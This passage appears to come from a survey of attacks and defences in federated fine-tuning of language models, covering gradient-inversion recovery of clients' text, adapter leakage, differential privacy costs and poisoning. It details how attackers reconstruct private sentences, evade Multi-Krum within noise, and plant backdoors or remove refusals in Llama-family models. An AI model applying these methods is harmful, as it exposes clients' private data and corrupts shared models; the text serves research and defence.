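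In the main example, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences of at most 16 tokens. The combined text contained up to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the model's width of 768. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and accepted no wrong ones.

The attack gets past DAGER's limit in three ways:

- **It reads the embedding matrix.** Under full fine-tuning of Pythia, the gradient for the input embeddings is non-zero only in the rows of tokens that the clients used. These rows identified 866 of the 921 tokens, with no false ones. McMahan and colleagues had described the same kind of leak for word counts in 2016.
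- **It uses a wider layer.** The attacker combines this list with the gradient of a layer that is usually four times as wide as the model's attention input. What matters there is the number of different tokens, so a common word counts only once.
- **It removes what it has found.** The attacker calculates the gradients of the recovered sentences and subtracts them, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. The first pass found 51 sentences and seven more passes found the other 49.

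The attack is also fast on small models. With 64 sentences of at most 16 tokens each, it took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics card and recovered at least 84% of the sentences from Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

More text makes the attack less effective. With 512 very short sentences, it recovered 41% to 43% of them. In tests on emails, it recovered everything at lengths up to 48 tokens, but recovery dropped sharply at 96. At that length, a third of the sentences the attacker accepted were wrong, despite the abstract's claim of 100% precision.

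The full attack works only on models whose attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel within each block, as in Pythia and GPT-J. Many other language models, including LLaMA, run them one after the other. A reduced version of the attack recovered 38 of 2,208 sentences from GPT-2 across 12 tests, and seven of 32 from Mistral-7B.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests. This is partly because they counted a reconstruction as a failure even if only the last token was wrong. DAGER can't find the last token of a sentence because that token is never an input when a model learns to predict the next token.

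### How much adapters leak

Most federated fine-tuning sends adapters instead of full gradients. Petrov and colleagues tested DAGER on LoRA updates of rank 256 for LLaMA-2 and measured ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores of about 94 to 95. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't automatically protect the text. But the adapters in the earlier examples had much lower ranks, 8 and 32, and rank makes a large difference to the span check.

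Written as sums over tokens, the gradients for the two adapter matrices are

∇A = Σₜ (Bᵀδₜ) xₜᵀ and ∇B = Σₜ δₜ (Axₜ)ᵀ

LoRA's matrix A has only r rows, so its gradient can reveal at most r directions among the inputs, and none at the first step, when B is still zero. The gradient for B includes information from every input, but only after A has compressed each one to r numbers. With either gradient, the check can handle only about r tokens, compared with almost 4,096 with a full gradient of LLaMA-2.

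| What the client sends for one matrix | Tokens the check can handle |
|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter | about 8 |
| Rank-32 adapter | about 32 |
| Rank-256 adapter | about 256 |
| Full gradient | up to 4,095 |

An attacker can combine the adapters on different matrices in the same layer, which raises the limit on recoverable text by a small factor. With a rank-32 adapter, the attacker can still recover only a few sentences, and a clinical note of 500 tokens would be too long. Ordinary LoRA is an even bigger obstacle to the cross-client attack, because clients send no gradient for the embedding matrix.

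This limit applies to the span check and doesn't guarantee privacy. An update to a rank-32 adapter for LLaMA-7B still contains 16.8 million numbers, while a 500-token note drawn from a 32,000-token vocabulary contains at most about 7,500 bits. The update may well contain enough information to reconstruct the note by another method, such as gradient matching.

### Checking for a known record

Sometimes an attacker already has a text and only wants to know whether a client trained on it. A server that receives full gradients can test this by running the text through the first block and checking whether the results lie in the span of the second attention layer's gradient. DAGER makes this check thousands of times during a reconstruction, so a single check takes very little computation. The check doesn't use shadow models, so it remains possible even if Ren and colleagues were right to predict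 that membership inference with shadow models would be impractical against foundation models.

A curious client can do something similar with the cross-client attack, which calculates the gradient of each candidate sentence and tests whether the combined update contains it. The precision figures above are a rough guide to its reliability. Every sentence it accepted was correct in the main test, which used short film-review sentences, but only two thirds were correct in the test with emails of up to 96 tokens.

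Neither figure measures how well the test would distinguish a real hospital note from one that differs by a single diagnosis or date. Most wrong candidates in a reconstruction differ from the real text in more obvious ways. These tests also need the update from the round when the client used the text. Someone who has only the finished model would need a different kind of membership inference.

### Does a larger model protect the client?

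The attacks differ too much in their set-ups for a fair ranking. The table gives one test or group of tests for each.

| Attack | Model | Text behind the update | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | LLaMA-2 7B | 128 film-review sentences | One client's gradient | ROUGE-1 of 99.7 |
| GRAB | BERT, 110 million parameters | Texts of about 3 to 27 words | One client's gradient, labels and text lengths | Up to 92.9% recovered, with dropout off |
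| SOMP | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 16 reviews of up to 512 tokens | One client's gradient | Score of 76.4 |
| TIGER | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Passages of up to 256 tokens | One client's noisy gradient, batch size and text lengths | ROUGE-1 above 70 |
| Cross-client attack | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens | The average update of four other clients | 78% of sentences exact |

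A larger model does not protect clients from attacks based on the span check. The check can handle more tokens when a layer is wider, and the attacker can ignore most of the model's layers. Petrov and colleagues obtained scores above 99 on a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, although with only one sentence per batch.

But the amount of text an update can leak grows more slowly than the number of parameters, because it is limited by the width of the model's layers. LLaMA-2 7B has about 54 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, but its layers are only 5.3 times as wide, at 4,096 dimensions. Eight hospital notes of 500 tokens each would nearly reach the resulting limit of 4,096 tokens. A hospital that trains on 100 such notes in one round puts 50,000 tokens into its update, about 12 times the limit. DAGER could not recover those notes, even if the hospital used small mini-batches,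 because the update adds up the gradients from all the mini-batches.

The words in the notes may still leak. In LLaMA, a token enters the first layer as the same vector wherever it occurs, so repeating a word doesn't use up more dimensions. If the 100 notes contain fewer than 4,096 different tokens, the server could in principle work out which ones they are. A list of tokens is much less revealing than a complete note, but it could include the name of a rare disease.

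The choice of optimiser can also prevent recovery. The span argument relies on updates that are sums of gradients. Adam, which is common in language-model training, rescales every parameter separately, so its updates are not. When Shrikanth and colleagues used a version of Adam on the server, their attack recovered nothing, though they warn that an attack designed for Adam might still work. The same rescaling should disrupt the span check when clients train locally with Adam.

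A client is therefore most exposed if it sends a full gradient computed from a small amount of text. Full gradients of large models take a lot of bandwidth to send, which encourages clients to send adapter updates instead. Using adapters may protect their text more than the model's size does.

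## Measurements of privacy defences on large models

Clients can protect the text behind their updates by adding noise, encrypting the updates or sending less data. Ren and colleagues expected differential privacy and compression to keep working on foundation models. They were right about differential privacy's guarantee, which holds at any model size, but compression offers no guarantee. How much differential privacy reduces accuracy is less certain, because the most detailed measurements here come from language models with only 124 to 355 million parameters.

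### How noise grows with the model

To protect a whole client, the server clips every update to length C, sums the updates, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter of the sum. The resulting privacy guarantee, ε, depends on σ, the share of clients that take part in each round, and the number of rounds, but not on the number of trained parameters. With the same σ, client share and number of rounds, a text network with 5 million parameters and a language model with 6.7 billion get the same guarantee.

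The total noise grows with the number of model parameters, d. The noise vector's length is about σC√d, while the sum of n clipped updates can't be longer than nC. The table compares the two for σ = 1.

| What the clients train | d | Noise compared with the longest possible sum, 10 clients | Clients needed to make them equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg text network | 5 million | 224 times as long | 2,240 |
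| Rank-32 adapter | 16.8 million | 410 times as long | 4,100 |
| All parameters | 6.7 billion | 8,190 times as long | 81,900 |

Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) say in *The Federation Strikes Back* that a typical round has 5 to 10 clients when the clients are hospitals or data centres, and hundreds to thousands when they are phones. If so, a phone company might be able to hide one user's whole contribution to an adapter, but ten hospitals could hardly hide one hospital's.

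Hospitals can protect individual records instead. In differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), each hospital clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the batch's sum before taking a training step. A batch of 200 notes dilutes the noise as 200 clients would, and the server receives only noisy updates.

At ε = 1, though, the guarantee's factor of e, or about 2.7, applies only to a single note. For a patient with 20 notes, the factors multiply to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice.

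Within its scope, the differential privacy guarantee covers every attack on the noisy update, including gradient inversion. This follows from post-processing invariance. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no computation on a private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, prove a limit on the damage to the model. If training uses a fixed learning rate η, the noise can leave a lasting gap between the final loss and the best possible loss, of up to

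ηLC²σ² / 2c

where L and c are the largest and smallest rates at which the loss curves. A factor of d seems to be missing here, because the squared length of the noise is about σ²C²d. With that factor, the limit would be 1,340 times as high for the full language model as for the small network. But the proof assumes that the loss curves noticeably in every direction, so that noise in any direction does harm. For a pretrained model, this is probably far too pessimistic.

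### Why fine-tuning suffers less than expected

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, with three clients. Their rank-8 adapters had 1.57 million parameters. To protect one record at ε = 6 over 10,000 training steps with batches of 200 examples, they needed σ = 0.99. In each step, the noise was therefore about

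0.99 × √1,570,000 / 200 ≈ 6.2

times as long as the longest average gradient that clipping allows. Yet on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

Part of the explanation is that noise changes direction at every step, so over T steps it adds up to about √T times its length in one step. A useful gradient often keeps its direction, in which case it adds up to T times its length in one step.

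Most directions also seem to have little effect on a pretrained model. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, noise with standard deviation s in every parameter raises the loss by about

½ s² · trace(H)

on average. The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the loss curved in only 1,000 of 6.7 billion directions, the length of the noise that mattered would be about 32σC instead of 81,900σC. Freezing the other parameters would then make little difference to accuracy.

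Studies from 2021 and 2022 are consistent with this. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, training far fewer parameters did not make private fine-tuning of language models on pooled data much more accurate, as people had expected from the theory that it would.

Results for whole clients are less favourable to full fine-tuning. In *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication*, Kuo, Raje and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Reddit comments, treating each of 32,000 users as a client. Adding noise reduced accuracy much more for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. Among adapters of rank 1 to 256, higher ranks worked better without noise but lower ranks worked better with it, so the number of trained parameters can still matter.

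Ten Reddit users took part in each round of this experiment, but Kuo and colleagues calculated ε for hypothetical groups of 1,000, which dilute the noise 100 times more. This is a reasonable way to predict how a large phone network would do, but ten hospitals that used the same small amount of noise would have almost no privacy guarantee. *DP-DyLoRA* (Xu, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) also uses adapters to limit the noise for models that clients fine-tune on their own devices, and varies the adapters' rank during training.

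### Noise in both halves of an adapter

LoRA multiplies two matrices, B and A. If a client adds noise n to B and noise m to A, the product contains the noise terms Bm, nA and nm. Suppose every entry of n and m has standard deviation s. Each entry of nm is a sum of r products, so its standard deviation is s²√r. The noise under full fine-tuning would have standard deviation s, so the nm noise is s√r times as large. For rank 8 and s = 0.99 this ratio is 2.8, which matches an estimate by Sun and colleagues that LoRA produces about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning.

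This estimate probably exaggerates the problem because it sets s equal to σ. In training, the client multiplies the noise by the clipping bound and the learning rate, then divides it by the batch size. With the settings that Sun and colleagues tried, s is at most 0.005 in a single step, and the ratio is at most 1.4%. If noise accumulated over all 10,000 steps, the ratio would be between about 2% and 80%, depending on the settings.

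Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) simulated all three noise terms together in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*. They found that LoRA had less total noise than full fine-tuning when σ was small, and more when σ was large.

Sun and colleagues propose FFA-LoRA, which removes both Bm and nm by freezing A at its random starting values. However, the adapter can then respond only to r fixed, random combinations of each input.

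The table shows accuracy from both papers at ε = 1 for one record. LA-LoRA, Liu and colleagues' own method, trains B and A in alternate steps so that they never receive noise at the same time.

| Model and method | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, FFA-LoRA without noise | 94.3% | 90.4% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large, LoRA | 92.1% | 78.9% | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large, FFA-LoRA | 92.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 75.1% |
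| RoBERTa-Base, LoRA | 90.7% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 79.9% |
| RoBERTa-Base, FFA-LoRA | 91.1% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base, LA-LoRA | 92.7% | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.4% |

On RoBERTa-Large, differential privacy lowered FFA-LoRA's accuracy by about 2 points on SST-2 and QQP, but by 9 on QNLI and 10 on MNLI. With a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 6), accuracy fell by 3 points on QNLI and 6 on MNLI.

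Ordinary LoRA collapsed on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%. The noise may only have worsened training that was already unstable. Each client had 90% of its examples from a single class, and even without noise, LoRA's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Ordinary LoRA did not collapse in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different optimiser and 20 clients whose data differed less.

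The two teams also seem to disagree about rank. On QNLI at ε = 1, Sun and colleagues' plain LoRA scored about 81% at ranks 8 and 16 but only 58% at ranks 2 and 4, while Kuo and colleagues found that noise does less harm at low ranks. LoRA multiplies BA by a scaling factor, α/r, which may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues generally set α to 8. If they did so here, the factor was 4 at rank 2 and 1 at rank 8, so lower ranks amplified the noise. FFA-LoRA scored 82% to 83% at all four ranks.

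Freezing A does not always help. Kuo and colleagues found that FFA-LoRA did not beat plain LoRA, with or without noise, but did beat full fine-tuning. Several later methods therefore train both matrices. FedASK, from *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025), does this with two-stage sketching, and *DEeR* (2024) adjusts the noise to cancel the amplification. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) selects which matrix to train next in each layer, based on how training is going.

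LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradients by replacing each number with a weighted average of itself and its four neighbours. Liu and colleagues' weights cut the standard deviation of the noise to 52% of its original value. It is unclear why the useful part of the gradient survives, since the numbers in these matrices mostly have no natural order. On the language tasks, smoothing improved plain LoRA by less than one point.

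### Who the guarantee protects against

The two sets of results at ε = 1 do not offer the same protection. Sun and colleagues guarantee it for every update that a client sends, so it holds even against a curious server. Liu and colleagues' main guarantee covers outsiders who see the trained model. Against the server, their formula gives

ε_server = ε · √(N/q)

where N is the number of clients and q is the share that takes part in each round. With 20 clients and q = 0.2, an ε of 1 against outsiders becomes 10 against the server, where a single record could make a result about 22,000 times as likely. This may be one reason why the smaller model lost less accuracy.

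Differences between clients' data can also reduce accuracy more than noise does. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, LA-LoRA scored 80.8% at ε = 3 when clients' data differed moderately and 62.0% when it differed strongly. Tightening ε from 3 to 1 on the strongly differing data lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points. Both comparisons used Swin-B, a pretrained image model.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, where FFA-LoRA scored 17.1% and LoRA 15.7%. They do not state an ε for this test, so the result doesn't show how much privacy protection lowers accuracy on a model of that size.

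When defences protect single records, the evidence supports the 2024 prediction on easier classification tasks but is weaker for harder tasks and for models that write text. Protecting a whole client looks impractical in a federation of ten hospitals, even if each hospital trains only an adapter.

### Secure aggregation at the size of a language model

The overhead of secure aggregation grows with the length of the update. Adding ten 16-bit numbers without overflow takes 20 bits, so each upload grows by a quarter. The upload for a model with 7 billion parameters grows from 14 to 17.5 gigabytes, and the upload for the rank-32 adapter grows from 34 to 42 megabytes.

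With ten clients, each client also has to generate nine of the random vectors that hide the updates, one for every partner. A client's nine vectors take up about 158 gigabytes for the full model and less than 0.4 gigabytes for the adapter. At 1 gigabyte per second, generating them takes more than two and a half minutes per round for the full model and less than half a second for the adapter. Adapters therefore make secure aggregation practical for a group of hospitals. With 1,000 phones, though, each phone would have to generate about 54 gigabytes even for the adapter, unless it shared random numbers with only some of the others.

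Secure aggregation can also reduce the noise that differential privacy requires when clients don't trust the server. If ten clients each add enough noise to protect their own update, the average is about 3.2 times as noisy as it would be with a trusted server. But if the server sees only the sum, each client can add noise with standard deviation σC/√10, and the sum contains as much noise as a trusted server would have added. If two clients leave out their share, the standard deviation of the total noise falls to 89% of that level.

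Without noise, the sum of clients' updates can still leak text. The attack that recovered 100 of 128 sentences from other clients worked on an average of four updates. For the span check on full gradients of LLaMA-2 7B, the limit of about 4,096 tokens applies to all clients' text combined. With ten hospitals, that is about 410 tokens each, less than one 500-token clinical note. Mixing the updates helps here, but mainly because the sum contains more text.

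### Hiding updates and checking them

A server that can't see individual updates can't filter them for poison. One compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group sums, much like the buckets described earlier. One attacker can spoil a whole group. With n clients, f attackers and groups of size g, the median therefore has a guaranteed honest majority only if

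g < n / 2f

With 100 clients and ten attackers, groups can have at most four members. With ten clients and two attackers, they can have at most two, so the server receives the sum of only two hospitals' updates. If one of the two colludes with the server, the other has no protection. Model size does not affect this conflict.

The alternative is to compute the distances between updates without revealing the updates, as ByzSecAgg does for Multi-Krum. Computing them directly for ten clients takes about 750 million multiplications on hidden values for a rank-32 adapter and 300 billion for the full model. Each one takes more work than an ordinary multiplication, so adapters help here too. Clients could instead send a short summary for the server to check, but the scheme would then need a proof that the summary matches the hidden update. Otherwise a malicious client could send a poisoned update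 with the summary of an honest one.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted updates without reading them. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) object in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* that this encryption takes a lot of computation and does not stop attacks on the combined model. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) reduces the computation by encrypting only selected parts of each adapter. The protection then depends on what stays unencrypted, because each row of a gradient is a weighted sum of the client's inputs. If a batch has 50 tokens, 50 independent rows of a full gradient are enough to find the span of the inputs, even if the client encrypts all the other rows.

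### Does sending less hide anything?

Kuo and colleagues compressed updates by having clients train a whole adapter but send only its largest changes. On four datasets, this matched ordinary LoRA with 3 to 10 times less communication. On one of these, a set of newsgroup posts, clients reached 70% accuracy while sending only 1/64 of the entries. Kuo and colleagues did not measure whether compression made private data harder to recover.

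Mild compression probably gives little protection, because a gradient computed from b tokens is a matrix of rank at most b. A 4096 by 4096 matrix of rank 50 is determined by about 407,000 numbers. If a client sends 10% of the entries, the server receives 1.68 million numbers, about four times as many, and may be able to fill in the rest. If the client sends only 1%, the server receives 168,000, which is generally too few. This count doesn't show that an attack would work, but it suggests that protecting a short text requires very strong compression.

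The positions of the entries can also leak information, as they do in the embedding gradient. If a client sends only its largest entries, the server can see where the client's data changed the model most.

Ren and Zhang treat pruning, which sets the smaller gradient entries to zero, as a defence against inversion. They prove that the error in a reconstruction is at least

‖g′ − g‖ / L_g

where g is the original gradient, g′ is the pruned one, and L_g limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. Good compression keeps ‖g′ − g‖ small, so this bound is weakest exactly where compression does the least damage to training. It also assumes that the attacker looks for data that would produce g′ itself. An attacker who knows about the pruning would compare only the entries that the client sent, and the bound doesn't cover this.

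*FedShield-LLM* (2025) combines pruning with encryption of the adapters. Encryption provides the protection against a curious server, while pruning can reduce how much clients have to encrypt. Once someone decrypts the combined adapter, it can leak the same information as a sum of pruned adapters that was never encrypted.

This evidence does not prove the prediction that compression would keep protecting clients. The reconstruction attacks showed that low-rank adapters limit the span check, but that limit comes from training fewer directions. Compression that drops entries from a full gradient after it is computed may not have the same effect.

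### Clipping and noise against poisoned updates

If the server clips updates and adds noise to protect whole clients, the privacy guarantee also limits the harm malicious clients can do. With f malicious clients, a harmful result can be at most about e^(fε) times as likely as without them. For two attackers, this factor is 7.4 at ε = 1 and almost 9 million at ε = 8, so the limit is useful only when ε is small. A guarantee for single records limits attackers even less, because an attacker can poison hundreds of records.

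This benefit is hard to get in practice. In the *FedGraph* experiments, the noise that removed every backdoor also made the model useless.

Noise that clients add themselves can help attackers. If each client clips its rank-32 adapter update to length C and adds noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter, the result is about 4,100σC long, although the client's data contributed at most C. At σ = 1, clipping the result back to length C would shrink the useful part thousands of times, so the server has to accept the longer updates. An attacker can then send a noiseless update of the same length, all in one harmful direction. With one attacker among ten clients, the harmful part of the average is about 410σC long, while the honest clients' data contributes at most 0.9C.

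Multi-Krum doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker's update is no further from the honest updates than those updates are from one another. In this setting, attackers can alter their updates more without being detected when the model is larger, because the noise grows with √d, where d is the number of model parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on three protocols in which clients add their own noise. Some attackers reversed the training objective but still followed the clipping and noise rules, while others ignored them. The researchers also designed adaptive attacks that keep malicious updates within the limits that Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean accept, and these attacks significantly degraded the shared model. The experiments used three datasets and only small networks, so they don't measure the effect of model size.

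One of the protocols shows the conflict between privacy and robustness especially clearly. In LDP-FL, each parameter w lies within a distance r of a centre c, and the client sends one of only two values:

c ± r · (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

An honest client picks between the two values at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to w. An attacker always picks the one it prefers, and the server can't reject it because honest clients send both values. The two values lie 2.2r from the centre at ε = 1 and 20r from it at ε = 0.1, so stronger privacy gives an attacker more influence. An honest client's average influence on a parameter is never more than r.

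An attack can also use up the clients' privacy budgets. Every round adds to what a client's updates reveal, so clients have to stop when they reach their agreed ε. As Wang and colleagues point out, if an attack has kept the model from converging by then, the clients can't simply train again.

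## Why the results disagree and what better tests would look like

The FreqFed defence stopped backdoors on one Llama model with 7 billion parameters but not on another. One team found malicious updates hard to distinguish from honest ones, while another built a working defence that relies on the difference between them. The models were about equally large, so size can't explain either disagreement, and the way researchers set up and scored their experiments explains much more.

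### Are malicious updates recognisable?

Ye and colleagues compared the directions of whole updates without using labels. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled updates, so it could learn how malicious updates differ from honest ones. Suppose that honest updates are random noise of length 1, spread evenly over the 3.4 million numbers in an adapter, and that malicious updates also contain a shift of length 0.01 in a fixed direction. The shift changes the distance between two updates by about 0.0025%, while chance changes it by about 0.04%. But along the direction of the shift, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,400,000, or about 0.0005. The shift is about 18 times as large, so a classifier that has learned the direction would almost never miss it.

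The plot in which Tao and colleagues show the two groups separating is weak evidence, because they made it partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. Ten clients taking ten steps in each of ten rounds produce at most 1,000 update vectors, each with about 41,000 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, some direction can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

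The classifier's results in separate training runs are better evidence. When it judged only each client's final update, it caught every malicious update on Llama and flagged 2.5% to 17% of honest ones. But it may have learned to recognise a dataset instead of an attack, because in each test all the honest clients used one collection of conversations and all the attackers used another. An easy control would be an honest client trained on the safe answers in BeaverTails, which cover similar topics. If the classifier flagged this client too, it would be reacting to the subject matter.

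The comparison by Ye and colleagues also needs a control. Their ten clients formed five pairs, with both clients in a pair using the same data source. If even the clients within a pair did not look alike, the measure was too crude to detect any difference in data, malicious or not. Ye and colleagues report no distinct clusters, which suggests that this may have happened.

Someone could settle the question by saving every update from one training run and applying both methods to rounds 1, 10 and 100. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained by ten clients over 100 rounds, the updates would take up about 8 gigabytes with rank-8 adapters, compared with 14 terabytes for full updates.

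### What else differed

The five studies that tested old defences on language models had little in common beyond the defences.

| Study | Attackers' aim | Clients (per round) | Malicious clients | What clients train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Stop refusals | 10 (3), also 50 and 100 | 30% | Rank-32 adapter |
| Tao and colleagues | Stop refusals | 10 (3) | 20% to 50% | Rank-8 adapter |
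| Chen and colleagues | Plant a backdoor | 10 (10) | Up to 40% | Rank-32 adapter |
| Li and colleagues, *FedLNS* | Worsen predictions | 200 (20) | Up to 40% | Whole model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Plant a backdoor through poisoned data | 10 | None | Adapter |

Even attacks with the same aim can face different obstacles. Ye and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama2-7B, so the model probably learned to refuse mainly from the honest clients' conversations, and the attackers had to outweigh those conversations. Chen and colleagues started from Llama2-7B-Chat, which had learned to refuse before federated training, so their attackers had to undo existing behaviour.

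Drawing three clients from ten also fits neither of the two common kinds of federation that Khan and colleagues describe. In one, up to about 100 organisations all take part in every round. In the other, the server draws a tiny fraction of a huge population of devices. With three clients drawn from ten, attackers outnumber honest clients in 18% of rounds.

*Back to the Drawing Board* found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on attempts to ruin the model, except when attackers wrote their updates directly and the server used plain averaging. But only 1% of the clients were malicious, so attackers would practically never have had a majority in a round, and the experiments could hardly test what happens when they do.

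All five studies used fixed attacks, and four of them compared the old rules with the researchers' own defence. The new defences benefited from tuning. Tao and colleagues designed their weighting around a score of 0.8 because honest updates in their experiments typically scored below it and malicious ones above it. Chen and colleagues tried several similarity thresholds for FedGraph and adopted 0.80, at which it caught 95.5% of malicious updates, compared with 85% at 0.70. A fair comparison would give the trimmed mean or FLAME the same number of tuning attempts and choose all the settings on attacks that do not appear in the final test.

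### Changing only the size

None of the five studies varied model size while keeping everything else the same. Ye et al. used a single model. Tao et al. and Chen et al. compared models of similar size from different families, and the three models in *FedLNS* were trained on different texts. These experiments therefore can't show that a defence failed because the model was large.

Some older experiments did vary model size, but they measured how easily an attack worked. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) varied the width of a federated model's embedding and hidden layers from 25 to 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and above and harder below, although the narrower models also did worse at their main task. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found a similar pattern outside federated learning. The attack never succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters,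 sometimes succeeded at 5 million, and consistently succeeded at 30 million.

*XFED* (2026) compares network architectures on small pictures of clothing and concludes that a deeper network gives no protection against its attack, in which malicious clients do not coordinate. However, those networks differed in more than size. The privacy experiments with the DAGER attack came closer to isolating the effect of size, because they used two sizes of GPT-2.

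If larger models are easier to backdoor, a high attack success rate on a large model does not by itself show that the defence works less well there. A defence might cut attack success from 40% to 10% on a small model and from 90% to 60% on a large one. Both are drops of 30 percentage points, but the defence stops three quarters of the successful attacks on the small model and only a third on the large one. Researchers would need to run plain averaging at every size, report both the absolute and the relative reduction, and decide in advance which one they mean by "works less well".

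### When the score measures something else

A backdoor score is hard to interpret unless we know how often the same behaviour occurs without the trigger. The table gives means over five backdoors in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, all under plain averaging.

| Model and attackers' goal | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, insulting answers | 1% | 68% |
| Llama, answers to harmful requests | 44% | 47% |
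| Qwen, answers to harmful requests | 30% | 32% |
| Mistral, answers to harmful requests | 51% | 43% |

The insults are a genuine backdoor, but the scores for harmful requests mostly reflect lost refusals on Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Mistral gave fewer harmful answers with the trigger than without it. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but the near-zero rates for insults show which column is which.) The main comparison also has no model trained without attackers, so we can't tell from it how many of these requests an unattacked model would have answered.

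*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) follows better practice in its tests of non-federated fine-tuning. For attacks that make a model insert certain code, it reports how often the code appears in responses to prompts with the trigger and to contrasting prompts. It uses other measures for attacks with other goals, so a reader can't rank all the attacks by a single number.

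Safety scores depend on how answers are scored. Those in earlier sections mostly came from string matching, which looks for fixed phrases. It can count a harmful answer as safe because it begins with an apology, or a safe answer as unsafe because it uses none of the expected phrases. Tao and colleagues also had another language model score each answer. The table compares the two scores for Llama when three of the ten clients were malicious and the honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat. LASA is an aggregation rule that thins out updates layer by layer.

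| Rule | String matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Plain averaging | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| LASA | 61.7 | 16.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| DnC | 60.0 | 16.9 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 18.5 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow-level | 91.9 | 77.1 |

LASA was the best of the old rules by string matching, recovering about a quarter of the lost safety. By the judge's scores, it recovered only 3%, and no old rule recovered more than a tenth. The new defence did well on both measures in this test, but not in every other one. When honest clients trained on WildChat and the share of attackers rose from 30% to 50%, its string-matching score went from 79 to 81 while its judge score fell from 51 to 42.

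The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the finished model instead of filtering updates. In one version, the server fine-tunes the combined adapter on 1,000 examples generated by a separate language model. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, this brought the string-matching score to 77.3, below the 82.9 of an unattacked model. The judge gave the repaired model 84.2 and the unattacked one 66.2. So the repair either fell short of the original safety or went well beyond it, depending on the measure. People should check a random sample of answers to find out which measure is closer to the truth. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

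### How much could be chance

Suppose that a model has probability p of giving the answer the attacker wants, and that researchers try n prompts. The 95% sampling margin is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Chen and colleagues used 100 test prompts for each goal, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a backdoor that never works in 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. Some of their rates must come from fewer usable answers, since a rate such as 7.35% is impossible with 100 answers and requires at least 68. The scores reported by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues fit 520 prompts, which gives a margin of about 4 points near 50%.

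The margin is wider for the difference between two scores. With 520 prompts for each score, it is about 6 points if the errors are independent. On Llama with WildChat, FLAME scored 6.0 points below plain averaging when the attackers trained on BeaverTails. That apparent harm is at the edge of the margin and could be chance. The gap was 12.3 points when the attackers trained on generated examples, and Safe-FedLLM's gain in the table above was 40 points. Both differences are too large for sampling error alone. Researchers could narrow the margin without running more prompts by publishing the result for every prompt. If two rules were tested on the same 520 prompts and disagreed on 50 of them, the margin for the difference would be about 2.7 points.

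None of this includes variation between training runs, which depends on the random order of the data, the sampling of clients and the starting adapter. Tao and colleagues provide a rough measure of it. They list results without malicious clients twice, once for each attack dataset, although no client uses either dataset in those runs. The paired string-matching scores differ by 0.2 to 2.5 points, so training without attackers looks fairly stable. Backdoors are probably less stable, as the erratic success rates in the *FedGraph* tests suggest.

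If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single run has a margin of error of about 20 points, however many prompts it uses. Three runs are also too few, because a standard deviation estimated from them alone is so uncertain that the margin for their average is about 25 points. Ten runs would reduce that margin to about 7 points.

For a similar reason, detection rates look more precise than they are. The rates for FedGraph are consistent with 80 malicious and 120 honest updates. These could come from one run of 20 rounds or two runs of 10, since the paper gives both round counts in different places. But the same four attackers produced the 80 malicious updates over repeated rounds, so they are not 80 independent tests.

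### An experiment that separates the causes

To find out whether a defence fails because of the model's size, the length of the update or the differences between clients, researchers would have to vary all three independently. One possible design is:

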